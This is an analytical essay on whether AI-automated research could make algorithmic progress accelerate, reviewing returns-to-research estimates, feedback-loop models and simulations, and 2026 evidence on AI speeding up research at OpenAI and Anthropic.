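Faster progress before research effort stops growing makes the later total gain much larger, but it does not make progress slow down more gradually. If efficiency had been growing at a steady rate, that rate halves after 1/(λ × earlier growth rate of effort) years, which is 14 months if λ is 1 and 28 months if λ is 0.5. With λ at 1, five years of fixed effort bring as much progress as 1.9 years did before, whether efficiency had been growing threefold or tenfold. With λ at 0.5, they bring as much as 2.7 years did.

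Progress in classical algorithms would slow much more gradually than in computer vision. The growth rates for linear programming imply that the number of authors in the field rose by only 7 or 8 per cent a year. If that number had stopped rising, the rate of progress would have taken about 14 years to halve. In computer vision, where the number of authors nearly doubled every year, it would have taken about 19 months. Both figures assume that λ is 1. Linear programming has a lower estimated r than vision, but its progress depended much less on growth in the number of researchers.

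Efficiency gains in machine learning would slow further if the largest training runs also stopped growing, since some measured gains depend on scale. Patel and Han compared methods and data at the same training budget and found that efficiency grew 1.57-fold a year. Starting from that pace, if research effort stopped growing, algorithms would be about 2.4 times as efficient after five years, compared with 9.5 times if that pace continued.

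### Why the estimates are uncertain

Research effort and efficiency have both risen steadily, so it is hard to show that one caused the other. *Estimating Idea Production* illustrates this problem using US data on researchers and total factor productivity, which have a correlation of 0.974. For estimating λ and β separately, 66 yearly observations provide only about as much information as three independent ones. Data like these can give a fairly good estimate of the ratio r, but only if research effort does affect efficiency.

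In the extreme case, λ and β are both close to zero, and efficiency improves over time whatever researchers do. Freezing research effort would then barely slow progress, and efficiency would still rise about 243-fold over five years. If λ were 0.39, as in chess, the gain would be 25-fold. The chess data are evidence against the extreme case for chess programs, but no comparable data exist for language models.

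Headcount is also a poor measure of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company's total staff may not grow at the same rate as its number of researchers. If AI companies hired mainly salespeople and support staff after ChatGPT's success, their research effort grew more slowly than their headcount. Headcount also leaves out compute and everyone working elsewhere. Using other measures of effort changes the worked example considerably, even with λ kept at 1 and efficiency tripling every year.

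| Measure of research effort | Growth in log points a year | r | Gain after five frozen years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and compute at OpenAI, weighted by spending | 1.15 | 0.96 | 6-fold |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 0.86 | 1.28 | 8-fold |
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 0.21 | 5.3 | 43-fold |

The last row uses growth of about 23 per cent a year, which Tadepalli reports but does not use for his main estimate. Leading companies probably benefit from outside research, so the right figure may lie between the extremes. Research spending, corrected for price changes, could in principle be a better measure of effort. But Cunningham and colleagues note that no existing price index suits AI research, where computing gets cheaper quickly and wages do not.

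The growth rates for efficiency and staff often come from different years. The estimate that efficiency triples each year is based mainly on models released between 2012 and 2023, but the staff figures start in late 2022. Tadepalli acknowledges a similar mismatch in his estimate, which relies largely on prices from April 2024 to November 2025. One longer comparison shows slightly slower efficiency growth. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the compute needed to match GPT-2's ability to predict text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

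The return to research may change. Eth and Davidson argue that it must eventually reach zero, because there is some limit to what fixed hardware can do, although they see no reason to think that limit is close. A gradual decline would matter less under frozen effort than when effort keeps growing. In the worked example, cumulative effort grows only as much over the five years as it used to grow in two, so the estimate of r does not have to hold far beyond past experience. A sudden change would matter more. Progress can jump with a new approach, as it did when a neural network improved Stockfish in 2020, or stall, as it did in the many families of algorithms that barely improved.

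Recent growth in research effort may also be much faster than staff numbers suggest, because AI systems now do some of the research. Cunningham and colleagues infer this from the 100-fold growth in the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding. They leave AI's contribution out of their estimate of r because spending on that compute was probably still small compared with spending on staff and experiments, and because their figure for efficiency growth comes from earlier years. An estimate based on 2026 data would need to include AI's contribution, since counting only people would attribute AI-assisted progress entirely to them and make r too high.

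## When better algorithms supply more researchers

The five-year calculation held research effort fixed and assumed that AI systems added nothing to it. Suppose instead that a company's stock of chips stops growing, but AI systems running on those chips do the research. Each gain in algorithmic efficiency then lets the chips do more research, which produces the next gain. Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends mostly on r, the return to research. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, the critical value.

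### What better algorithms buy

A company can use a better algorithm to run more AI researchers, run them faster, or make each one more capable. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that once AI systems match the best human researchers, ten times more effective compute would bring three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast. It would also raise their ability by about 1.2 standard deviations, measured by the spread of ability among people in the same profession. His evidence includes exams, on which GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. By this rule, a millionfold gain would turn 20,000 AI researchers working at 50 times human speed into roughly 20 million working at 200 times human speed, all well beyond the best human scientists.

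A growth equation needs a single number for all of this, so Eth and Davidson count any improvement as one doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling the number of copies would. Under this definition η is 1, so the earlier condition for acceleration, λη > β, becomes r > 1.

### Three runs of the loop

Eth and Davidson explain the loop with an imaginary laboratory that starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. The ideas in the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Each later doubling needs more papers than the last because the easier ideas come first. In the three runs below, the number of papers needed grows by a factor of 3, 2 or 1.5 with each doubling.

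| Doubling of efficiency | Researchers at work | Papers needed triple | Papers needed double | Papers needed grow by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 papers, 6.8 months | 16 papers, 2 months | 6.8 papers, 0.8 months |
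| Time for ten doublings | | 19 years | 20 months | 7.5 months |
| Return to research, r | | 0.63 | 1 | 1.7 |

The workforce doubles at every step, so the outcome depends on whether the work for the next doubling more than doubles. In general,

length of next doubling = length of last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. In the right-hand run, the doubling times shrink so quickly that the formula gives infinite efficiency after eight months.

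Software can improve a great deal even as its progress slows. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but the software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is very roughly as fast as leading AI systems have been improving from better software and more hardware combined. If r is 3 instead, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, and the formula gives infinite improvement in less than three months.

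### The case for acceleration

Eth and Davidson estimate that r is between 0.5 and 2 with fixed hardware. Progress may or may not accelerate within that range, but they consider acceleration fairly likely if AI systems take over all of AI research.

Eth and Davidson also expect progress to jump as soon as AI systems can do all the research. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that could train a leading model in 2025 could probably use the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies. They expected this number to reach many millions within a few years. If the first systems able to do all the research need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Efficiency gains would later reduce that computing time. Their rough guess is that the time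 for software to double would fall from six months to one or two.

Training time could slow the loop. If every new generation of models took months to train, progress could not keep accelerating, however fast the AI researchers thought. But a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training takes two months and efficiency improves 30-fold, the company can cut training to about three weeks and still give the new model ten times as much effective compute as the last one.

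### A simulation of the burst

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated what would happen after full automation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). At the start, AI replaces each researcher at a company with 30 systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research thought increases 900-fold. The number of chips then stays the same. The rule for doublings has one more term than before:

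length of next doubling = length of last doubling × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles if the number of AI researchers suddenly doubles. It was 1 in the imaginary laboratory. Davidson and Houlden use about 0.3, because they attribute half of software progress to experiments and because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. A lower p makes both acceleration and slowdown more gradual. With r at 3, each doubling takes 87 per cent as long as the last if p is 0.3, compared with 63 per cent if p is 1. Davidson and Houlden also set the elasticity of substitution between thought and experiments to 1, which rules out a ceiling.

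| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Return to thought when experiment compute is fixed, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Gain in pace from more researchers, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Room left for efficiency gains | 10⁶ | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁶ |

The estimate of the immediate speed-up draws on surveys and calculations that gave figures mostly between 10 and 28. Its median was set lower because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easier improvements.

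Davidson and Houlden reach their median r of 1.2 by adjusting the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, and each adjustment is a judgement. They first double the estimate because efficient training also produces more capable researchers. Accounting for post-training raises the figure to about 4. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because some past gains depended on larger hardware, and to 1.2 because ideas would get harder to find by 2030. Without the doubling for more capable researchers, the same steps would give about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start.

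Davidson and Houlden express the results in years of AI progress at the recent pace, and credit half of that progress to software and half to compute. Three years of progress from software alone therefore means six years of ordinary software progress, or a thousandfold increase in effective compute. In the simulation, the chance of fitting at least three years of progress into one year is 57 per cent, and the chance of fitting in at least ten is 18 per cent. The chances of fitting the same amounts into four months are 41 and 12 per cent.

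Acceleration explains less of the 57 per cent than it seems to. A constant sixfold speed-up in software progress would bring three years of AI progress in one year without any feedback. The immediate speed-up is above six in about 60 per cent of draws from the range in the table, so the draws in which progress later accelerates seem roughly to balance those in which it slows. Ten years of progress in four months does require acceleration, because even the highest starting speed would bring only about five years in that time if it stayed constant.

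Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which training must get shorter as progress speeds up. Each time the pace doubles, the laboratory gives up one doubling of software to halve its training time. With x = p(1/r − 1), each doubling takes 2^(x/(1+|x|)) times as long as the last, instead of 2^x. The chances changed by two percentage points at most, because the rule softens slowdowns as well as accelerations. In another version, AI took over research gradually, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32 per cent, probably because that version starts earlier, when r is higher and more room for improvement remains.

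### How much better can algorithms get?

No algorithm will let a pocket calculator do the thinking of a top scientist, so efficiency gains on fixed chips must have a limit. In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software efficiency and reaches zero at that limit. At the median values, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings. Progress therefore accelerates for less than two of the eleven available orders of magnitude and slows over the rest.

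Davidson and Houlden estimate the limit by comparing AI with people. A human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime. They assume that training the first AI system able to do all AI research takes about 10²⁸ operations, which is 10,000 times as many, or 100 to 1 million times allowing for uncertainty. They then list ways learning could be more efficient than it is in people.

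| Source of improvement beyond human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
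| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The largest item comes from the Chinchilla scaling rule of training on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. A brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses, its nearest equivalent to parameters, but takes in only about 10⁹ seconds of experience in 30 years. Nobody knows whether the same rule applies to brains, but if it does, people learn from far too little data for the size of their brains.

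The gains multiply to between 10⁴ and 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden reduced the upper figure to 10¹⁰ because it seemed extremely high and some items might overlap. Including the gap between AI and people gives their range of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶. Researchers have measured nothing close to this in machine learning. The largest well-documented gain Davidson and Houlden cite is about a hundredfold over three years. But that gain was a fall in the compute needed to match an old model. There may be more room to build better models with the same compute, which is what the simulation needs.

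One critic asked why better learning algorithms should bring a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits barely constrain the answer. The critic worried that the mathematics made the forecast look better supported than it was. Davidson replied that the simulation is only four lines of code, and that writing it down lets other people substitute their own inputs. To estimate the limits, he had asked people to guess the size of each gain and others to review the results. He conceded that the real uncertainty was much wider than his range, so very dramatic outcomes deserved more probability. He still thought the estimates were informative, because r may already be below 1 and ten orders of magnitude is a large gain by the standards of most technologies.

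The critic is right about the limits, but they matter little for the more modest forecast of three years' progress in one. When Davidson raised the top of the range for gains beyond human learning from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁶, the chance of three years' progress in one barely changed, while the chance of ten years' progress in one rose by about ten percentage points. The three-year forecast depends more on the immediate speed-up, and estimates of that speed-up come largely from asking a few AI researchers to imagine a laboratory unlike any they have worked in. Davidson also accepts that the simulation neglects training data. AI systems would have to create their own data, with no new source as convenient as the internet.

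### Can many weak researchers replace a strong one?

If a more able researcher counts as some number of copies of an ordinary one, then enough ordinary copies can match anyone. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard growth equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. Davidson had already acknowledged this problem. He measures how many extra copies a small gain in ability is worth, then applies the same ratio to much larger gains. This requires extra copies to stay useful without limit, which is unrealistic for real copies. He hopes this error roughly cancels the error from treating ability as copies.

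Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks. In his model, capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. People do the remaining tasks. Because the tasks depend on one another, too little work on some of them limits total research output. The table below uses his formula, with his value of 0.61 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, to show research output as a multiple of what the human staff would produce without AI.

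| Share of tasks AI can do | AI supplies 10 times the staff's thought | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 958 | 134,000 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, output cannot reach six times its original level however efficient AI becomes, because people must still do the other half. Expanding the range of tasks AI can do also soon stops helping if AI doesn't become more efficient. When AI supplies ten times as much thought as the staff, output stays at 11 whether AI can do 90 or 99 per cent of the tasks, since the chips and the staff together supply only 11 units of work. Learning new tasks spreads the same compute more thinly. The AI workforce stays the same size, so its progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

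Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires two returns to be above 1, and the lower one sets the pace in the long run:

efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability return = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

The lower σ is, the faster the share of work left to people has to shrink.

### Tadepalli's estimates

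The efficiency return is the 1.07 from the previous section, which is efficiency growth of 0.92 log points a year divided by staff growth of 0.86. The 0.92 is a weighted average, with half the weight on an estimate of 1.17 for running models and half on three estimates for training, including one of only 0.09 that excludes gains from larger scale. With the estimate for running models alone, the return would be 1.36. If research effort also included experiment compute, it would have grown by about 1.15 log points a year, and the return would be 0.80. Both choices are defensible, and they put the result on opposite sides of 1.

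Nobody has a list of all the tasks in AI research, so capability is harder to measure. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, and assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. To find out how much work lies in long tasks, he took 96 tasks that METR had timed skilled people doing and fitted a curve to those longer than four hours. On this curve, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. The curve's exponent is 1.31. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, a rate of 1.93 log points a year, and he attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. So

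capability return = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

or 3.45 before rounding the inputs. Each doubling of cumulative research effort would shrink the human-only share about 2.5-fold, and would raise the most that research could achieve with unlimited AI thought about 11-fold.

This looks well above 1, but only 15 of the 96 tasks took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Research projects lasting months are far outside the data. If the curve starts at one hour instead of four, its exponent falls to 0.52 and the capability return falls to about 1.4.

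Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges that cover the published evidence. In 49 per cent of the draws, both returns were above 1. In 37 per cent, only the capability return was above 1; in 7 per cent, only the efficiency return was; and in another 7 per cent, neither was. He warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an acceleration, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose, which come from noisy records of past AI development, and because the model leaves out experiment compute.

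He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it had the lower return in 80 per cent of draws. Better data on how fast efficiency improves would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with only 24 per cent for exact knowledge of everything else. The central estimate is so close to the threshold for acceleration that lowering the efficiency return by about 6 per cent would prevent acceleration in the model.

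Part of the original objection still applies to Tadepalli's own model. Within a single task, the model treats doing the work better as equivalent to doing it with less compute, so enough mediocre attempts at choosing a research direction equal one brilliant choice. He finds this assumption easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole. Under it, AI with better judgement than any human researcher counts only as more efficient. The model also always leaves some tasks to people, so it cannot describe a fully automated laboratory.

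### Fifteen per cent per point

The approach of Cunningham and colleagues needs no list of tasks. They multiply the strengths of three links in the loop, and progress accelerates if

return to research × gain in research effort per point of capability × points of capability gained from efficiency > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 and measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Across past models, each log point of training compute (a factor of about 2.7) added about 6.5 points to the index, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. The middle term must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each point has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which must roughly double research effort to keep the loop going. Claude Opus 4.8 scores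 one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Engineers whom Anthropic later surveyed said that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated, and gains on human tasks are also larger than gains in research as a whole, which needs experiments too. If the true gain was twofold, each point added about 4 per cent.

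This makes it unlikely that the loop was sustaining itself on average over that period, but the average could hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those would have been worth about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the value of a point is rising. The threshold also depends on the return to research, and if that return were 2 instead of 1, well within the range of published estimates, the threshold would fall to just under 8 per cent, below the observed 9 per cent.

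Another calculation from their figures gives a lower value. Older studies of the trade-off between training and running models imply that one extra point is as useful as having 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. The gain to research is proportional to the share of the research budget spent on running them. If that share were a tenth, a point would be worth 1.5 to 3 per cent. The share would have to be at least half to reach the threshold. No company publishes this share, and the studies are out of date.

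### Spurts

AI may speed up only some kinds of research on algorithms, and any speedup can stop. By Amdahl's law, if AI improves only one of two processes that each use half of the training compute, overall efficiency can at most double. An algorithm can also be close to its limit. If the low-level code that runs on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest boosts where AI can easily check its results, such as in making trained models run faster, and smaller boosts in designing new kinds of network.

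An acceleration could also stay within AI research. AI might become extremely good at improving algorithms without improving as much at jobs whose results are hard to check or for which training data is scarce. Algorithmic efficiency would then grow faster and faster, with much less effect on the wider economy.

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues add a separate loop in which AI finds ways to run models with less compute, and the freed compute runs more copies to do research. The strengths of the two loops add, so together they could sustain an acceleration that the main loop could not sustain alone. They cite a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but gained little more after a few thousand dollars per run, which suggests that extra copies currently add little.

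### Where the two models disagree

Both papers estimate a return to research close to 1, but they combine it with other quantities differently. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the links, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. In Tadepalli's model, the lower return determines the outcome, so surplus capability cannot make up for slow efficiency gains. That result follows from his assumption that research tasks depend on one another in the same way at every level of automation. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this assumption by measuring how much each new model helps, but that measurement can change with every release.

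Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, and mostly measures how quickly they become cheaper to run. Cunningham and colleagues measure efficiency in training and count experiments as part of research effort, so their condition, unlike Tadepalli's, can weaken as experiments become scarce.

The 9 per cent figure describes the loop in 2025 and early 2026, while Tadepalli's conditions describe where it leads in the long run if recent trends continue. A loop too weak to sustain itself today could still meet those conditions later, once AI does most of the research. The two models give different results for a company whose AI learned new research tasks every month but needed no less compute to run. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress could accelerate for as long as each new AI model raised productivity enough. Tadepalli's model predicts that the acceleration would fade,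 because the same chips would have to handle more and more tasks.

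## What AI has done to research output so far

The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much AI systems already add to research. OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most about this. At both companies, effective thinking time has very probably grown faster in 2026 than staff or chips, though how much faster depends on the measure. At OpenAI, hours of AI work rose more than tenfold in five months, while the success rate on research tasks that take a few hours doubled between March and October. Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to, and this rate of improvement is the measure closest to research output. Both companies kept adding chips, so none of these figures was measured at fixed compute.

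### Hours, tokens and experiments

OpenAI's researchers work with agents, AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The news site Infobae (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. If OpenAI's supply of chips grew at the rate Epoch AI expects for the company's spending on compute this year, roughly threefold, it increased only about 1.6-fold in those five months. In that case, most of the extra agent time must have come from giving agents a larger share of the chips or from using less compute per hour of agent work.

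Counting an agent's hour the same as a researcher's overstates thinking time, because an agent that watches a training run overnight adds many hours but little thought. Counted that way, thinking time per researcher would have risen four- or fivefold.

The number of experiments has increased much less. Ramez Naam, a futurist who wrote two posts for the blog Noahpinion in autumn 2026, notes from OpenAI's data that the company's use of tokens per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Since 1.6 is about the tenth root of 124, doubling the number of experiments would take a thousandfold increase in tokens at that rate. Agents may not have caused even the 1.6-fold rise, because OpenAI's available compute also grew significantly, as the company acknowledges in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). More thought could improve experiments without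 adding to their number, but OpenAI's agents do little of that thinking so far, since high-level planning accounts for a minimal fraction of their output.

Code is an even looser measure of research output. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into its products and internal systems. But according to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in the same document that it did not believe its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Once agents write the code, researchers spend their time on the steps that agents do less well, and those steps then limit how fast the research goes.

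### Success on single tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated how often agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent of the time at launching them and 25 per cent at writing code to run models for users.

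The last figure is surprising, because Cunningham and colleagues expected running trained models to be one of the areas where AI helps most. Perhaps speeding up an isolated piece of code is much easier than changing a large system that millions of people use.

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers give to agents. Even with the same model, the success rate will rise if researchers learn what agents are good at and fall if they hand over more ambitious tasks.

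An agent that succeeds 46 per cent of the time is still far from doing research on its own. If each success were independent of the others, its chance of completing five such tasks in a row, about two working days, would be about 2 per cent. In practice people step in, and in OpenAI's earlier data they did so at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Naam emphasises that between January and July, OpenAI's agents reached 80 per cent unaided success only on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, whereas benchmark scores implied about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models. He acknowledges that the two figures measure different things. A benchmark task comes with complete instructions and a clear test of success, but a researcher's request often leaves out things that colleagues would know. A researcher may also step in to save time when the agent would eventually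 have succeeded alone. Still, a sixteenfold gap is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat a benchmark time horizon as the length of research project AI can do alone.

People also still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI asked researchers to name who came up with the central ideas behind two recent models. They named only people for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

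Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar division, in which Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals. This weakness may be shrinking. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared models' suggestions for the next step in a research session with the human's choice, and the best model's suggestion was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

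### What staff believe

Anthropic's staff report large and fast-growing productivity gains from AI. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the median researcher said in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity, and that the average estimate for Mythos Preview was a fourfold increase. By October, users of the company's best internal model estimated a gain of about twelvefold, according to The Indian Express.

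People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who listed real tasks from their own projects, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards believed it had saved 20 per cent. But they took 19 per cent longer with AI, according to IBM.

Newer models speed programmers up, according to METR (2026), but METR can no longer measure the effect reliably with the same method. Some programmers refused to join the follow-up trial because they did not want to work without AI. Others left out the tasks they most wanted AI for, so the raw results probably understate the gain. The older trial shows that self-reports can be badly wrong, but not how much today's self-reports overstate the gain, if at all.

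Even if people report their own productivity gains accurately, AI progress speeds up by less than those gains. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that if engineers worked 1.6 times as fast, overall progress would be only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. This is because engineering is only part of the human work, human work is one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are one part of progress.

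OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. The survey had 101 respondents, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026).

These two answers together imply a value for the agents. Suppose that the elasticity of substitution between people and compute is 1, that w is the weight of compute, and that agents multiply a team's output by M. A team that would only just accept either loss has the same output with agents and fewer resources as it would have with full resources and no agents, so

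M × 0.6^(1 − w) = 1

M × 0.7^w = 1

The solution is w = 0.59 and M = 1.23. The weight is plausible, since it matches compute's share of OpenAI's spending on research compute and salaries in 2024. By this estimate, agents raise a team's output by 23 per cent, about as much as having 1.7 times as many people with the same compute. The estimate is less precise than it looks, because the answers behind it are round numbers about a hypothetical trade. But the answers suggest a far smaller gain than "twelve times as productive", and the difference is probably due more to the question asked than to the tools used.

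### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The best evidence about research output comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, spending on agents, and internal surveys, and they conducted about 15 interviews with key staff.

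METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

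A company could also get faster progress by enlarging its training runs more quickly. METR compared Anthropic's records of training compute with the change in pace and was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the change. Training compute kept growing and contributing to progress, as it had before.

In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent. If the pace of progress has doubled, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old pace, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

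The effect on algorithms alone would be larger. Suppose that growing compute supplied half of the old pace, as Davidson and Houlden assumed, and still supplies the same amount. With the old pace set to 1, better software then accounts for 1.5 of the new pace of 2. Without AI it would account for 0.7, so AI would have made software progress 2.1 times as fast. If thought has a weight of one third, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, that speedup takes about ten times as much thought for the same experiments. The twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is therefore less inconsistent with a doubled pace than it looks, but it is still weak evidence. METR gave the informal polls little weight because people answered them with little effort and because individual gains do not add up to the same gain for a company.

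The 80 per cent figure is much less certain than the speed-up itself. METR thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a likely example. The model was a big jump over its predecessors, but the people behind its main advances had no significant help from AI, according to Anthropic's interviews with them, described in a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Newer internal models make it less plausible that progress jumped once at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, which is a possible reading of the released models alone. When METR included the internal models, its estimate of the speed-up rose to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5.

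The index could mislead in either direction. It consists of easily checked tasks, on which AI improves fastest, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But it may miss what matters for research. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, one of the internal models scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, about a month's progress, although it did much better than Mythos Preview on Anthropic's test of whether a model could substitute for its researchers.

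Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose only that material had been removed and which findings depended on it. According to ETV Bharat (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by exactly how much. METR's own team also disagreed about parts of the assessment, according to Scripps News.

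OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. According to iXBT, OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index. That is 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI gives for the whole frontier since late 2024, though the two periods overlap. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures are not directly comparable, but the difference is a reason not to assume that METR's finding at Anthropic holds across the industry.

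### What more copies buy

In Eth and Davidson's imaginary laboratory, doubling the number of AI researchers doubled the number of papers. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and others, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is more optimistic. Naam points out that it assumes doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast.

In an October post, Naam compares these assumptions with experiments in which groups of agents worked on the same problem. More agents finish a long list of separate problems sooner, but adding agents does much less to help the group solve harder problems. In the clearest experiments with large groups, Naam found that the gains were logarithmic or weaker. With logarithmic gains, each doubling of the number of agents adds the same amount, so going from 500 agents to 1,000 helps no more than going from one to two.

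The table below shows how much this matters in the version of Eth and Davidson's laboratory where each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. In the last column, each doubling of researchers adds only one paper a month instead of doubling the number of papers.

| Doubling of efficiency | Researchers | Papers needed | Time if output doubles with researchers | Time if returns are logarithmic |
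|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 1.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Fourth | 8 | 6.8 | 0.8 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenth | 512 | 77 | 0.15 months | 7.7 months |
| All ten | | | 7.5 months | 32 months |

Progress accelerates for one step and then slows, because any steady percentage rise in the work required eventually overtakes logarithmic returns.

Naam acknowledges that the experiments are few and imperfect. A score capped at 100 per cent also has to flatten as it nears the cap, even if the group's real ability keeps rising. More importantly, the experiments only add copies of the same model, while better algorithms also make each copy more capable.

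Cunningham and colleagues took figures from older studies of the trade-off between training and running models. These figures imply that doubling training compute is worth as much as having 1.9 to 3.3 times as many copies. A laboratory could still gain from smarter copies even if extra copies soon stopped helping.

Letting a model think longer has limits similar to those of running more copies of it. On many tests, a model's score rises by a roughly constant amount each time it uses ten times as much computation to answer.

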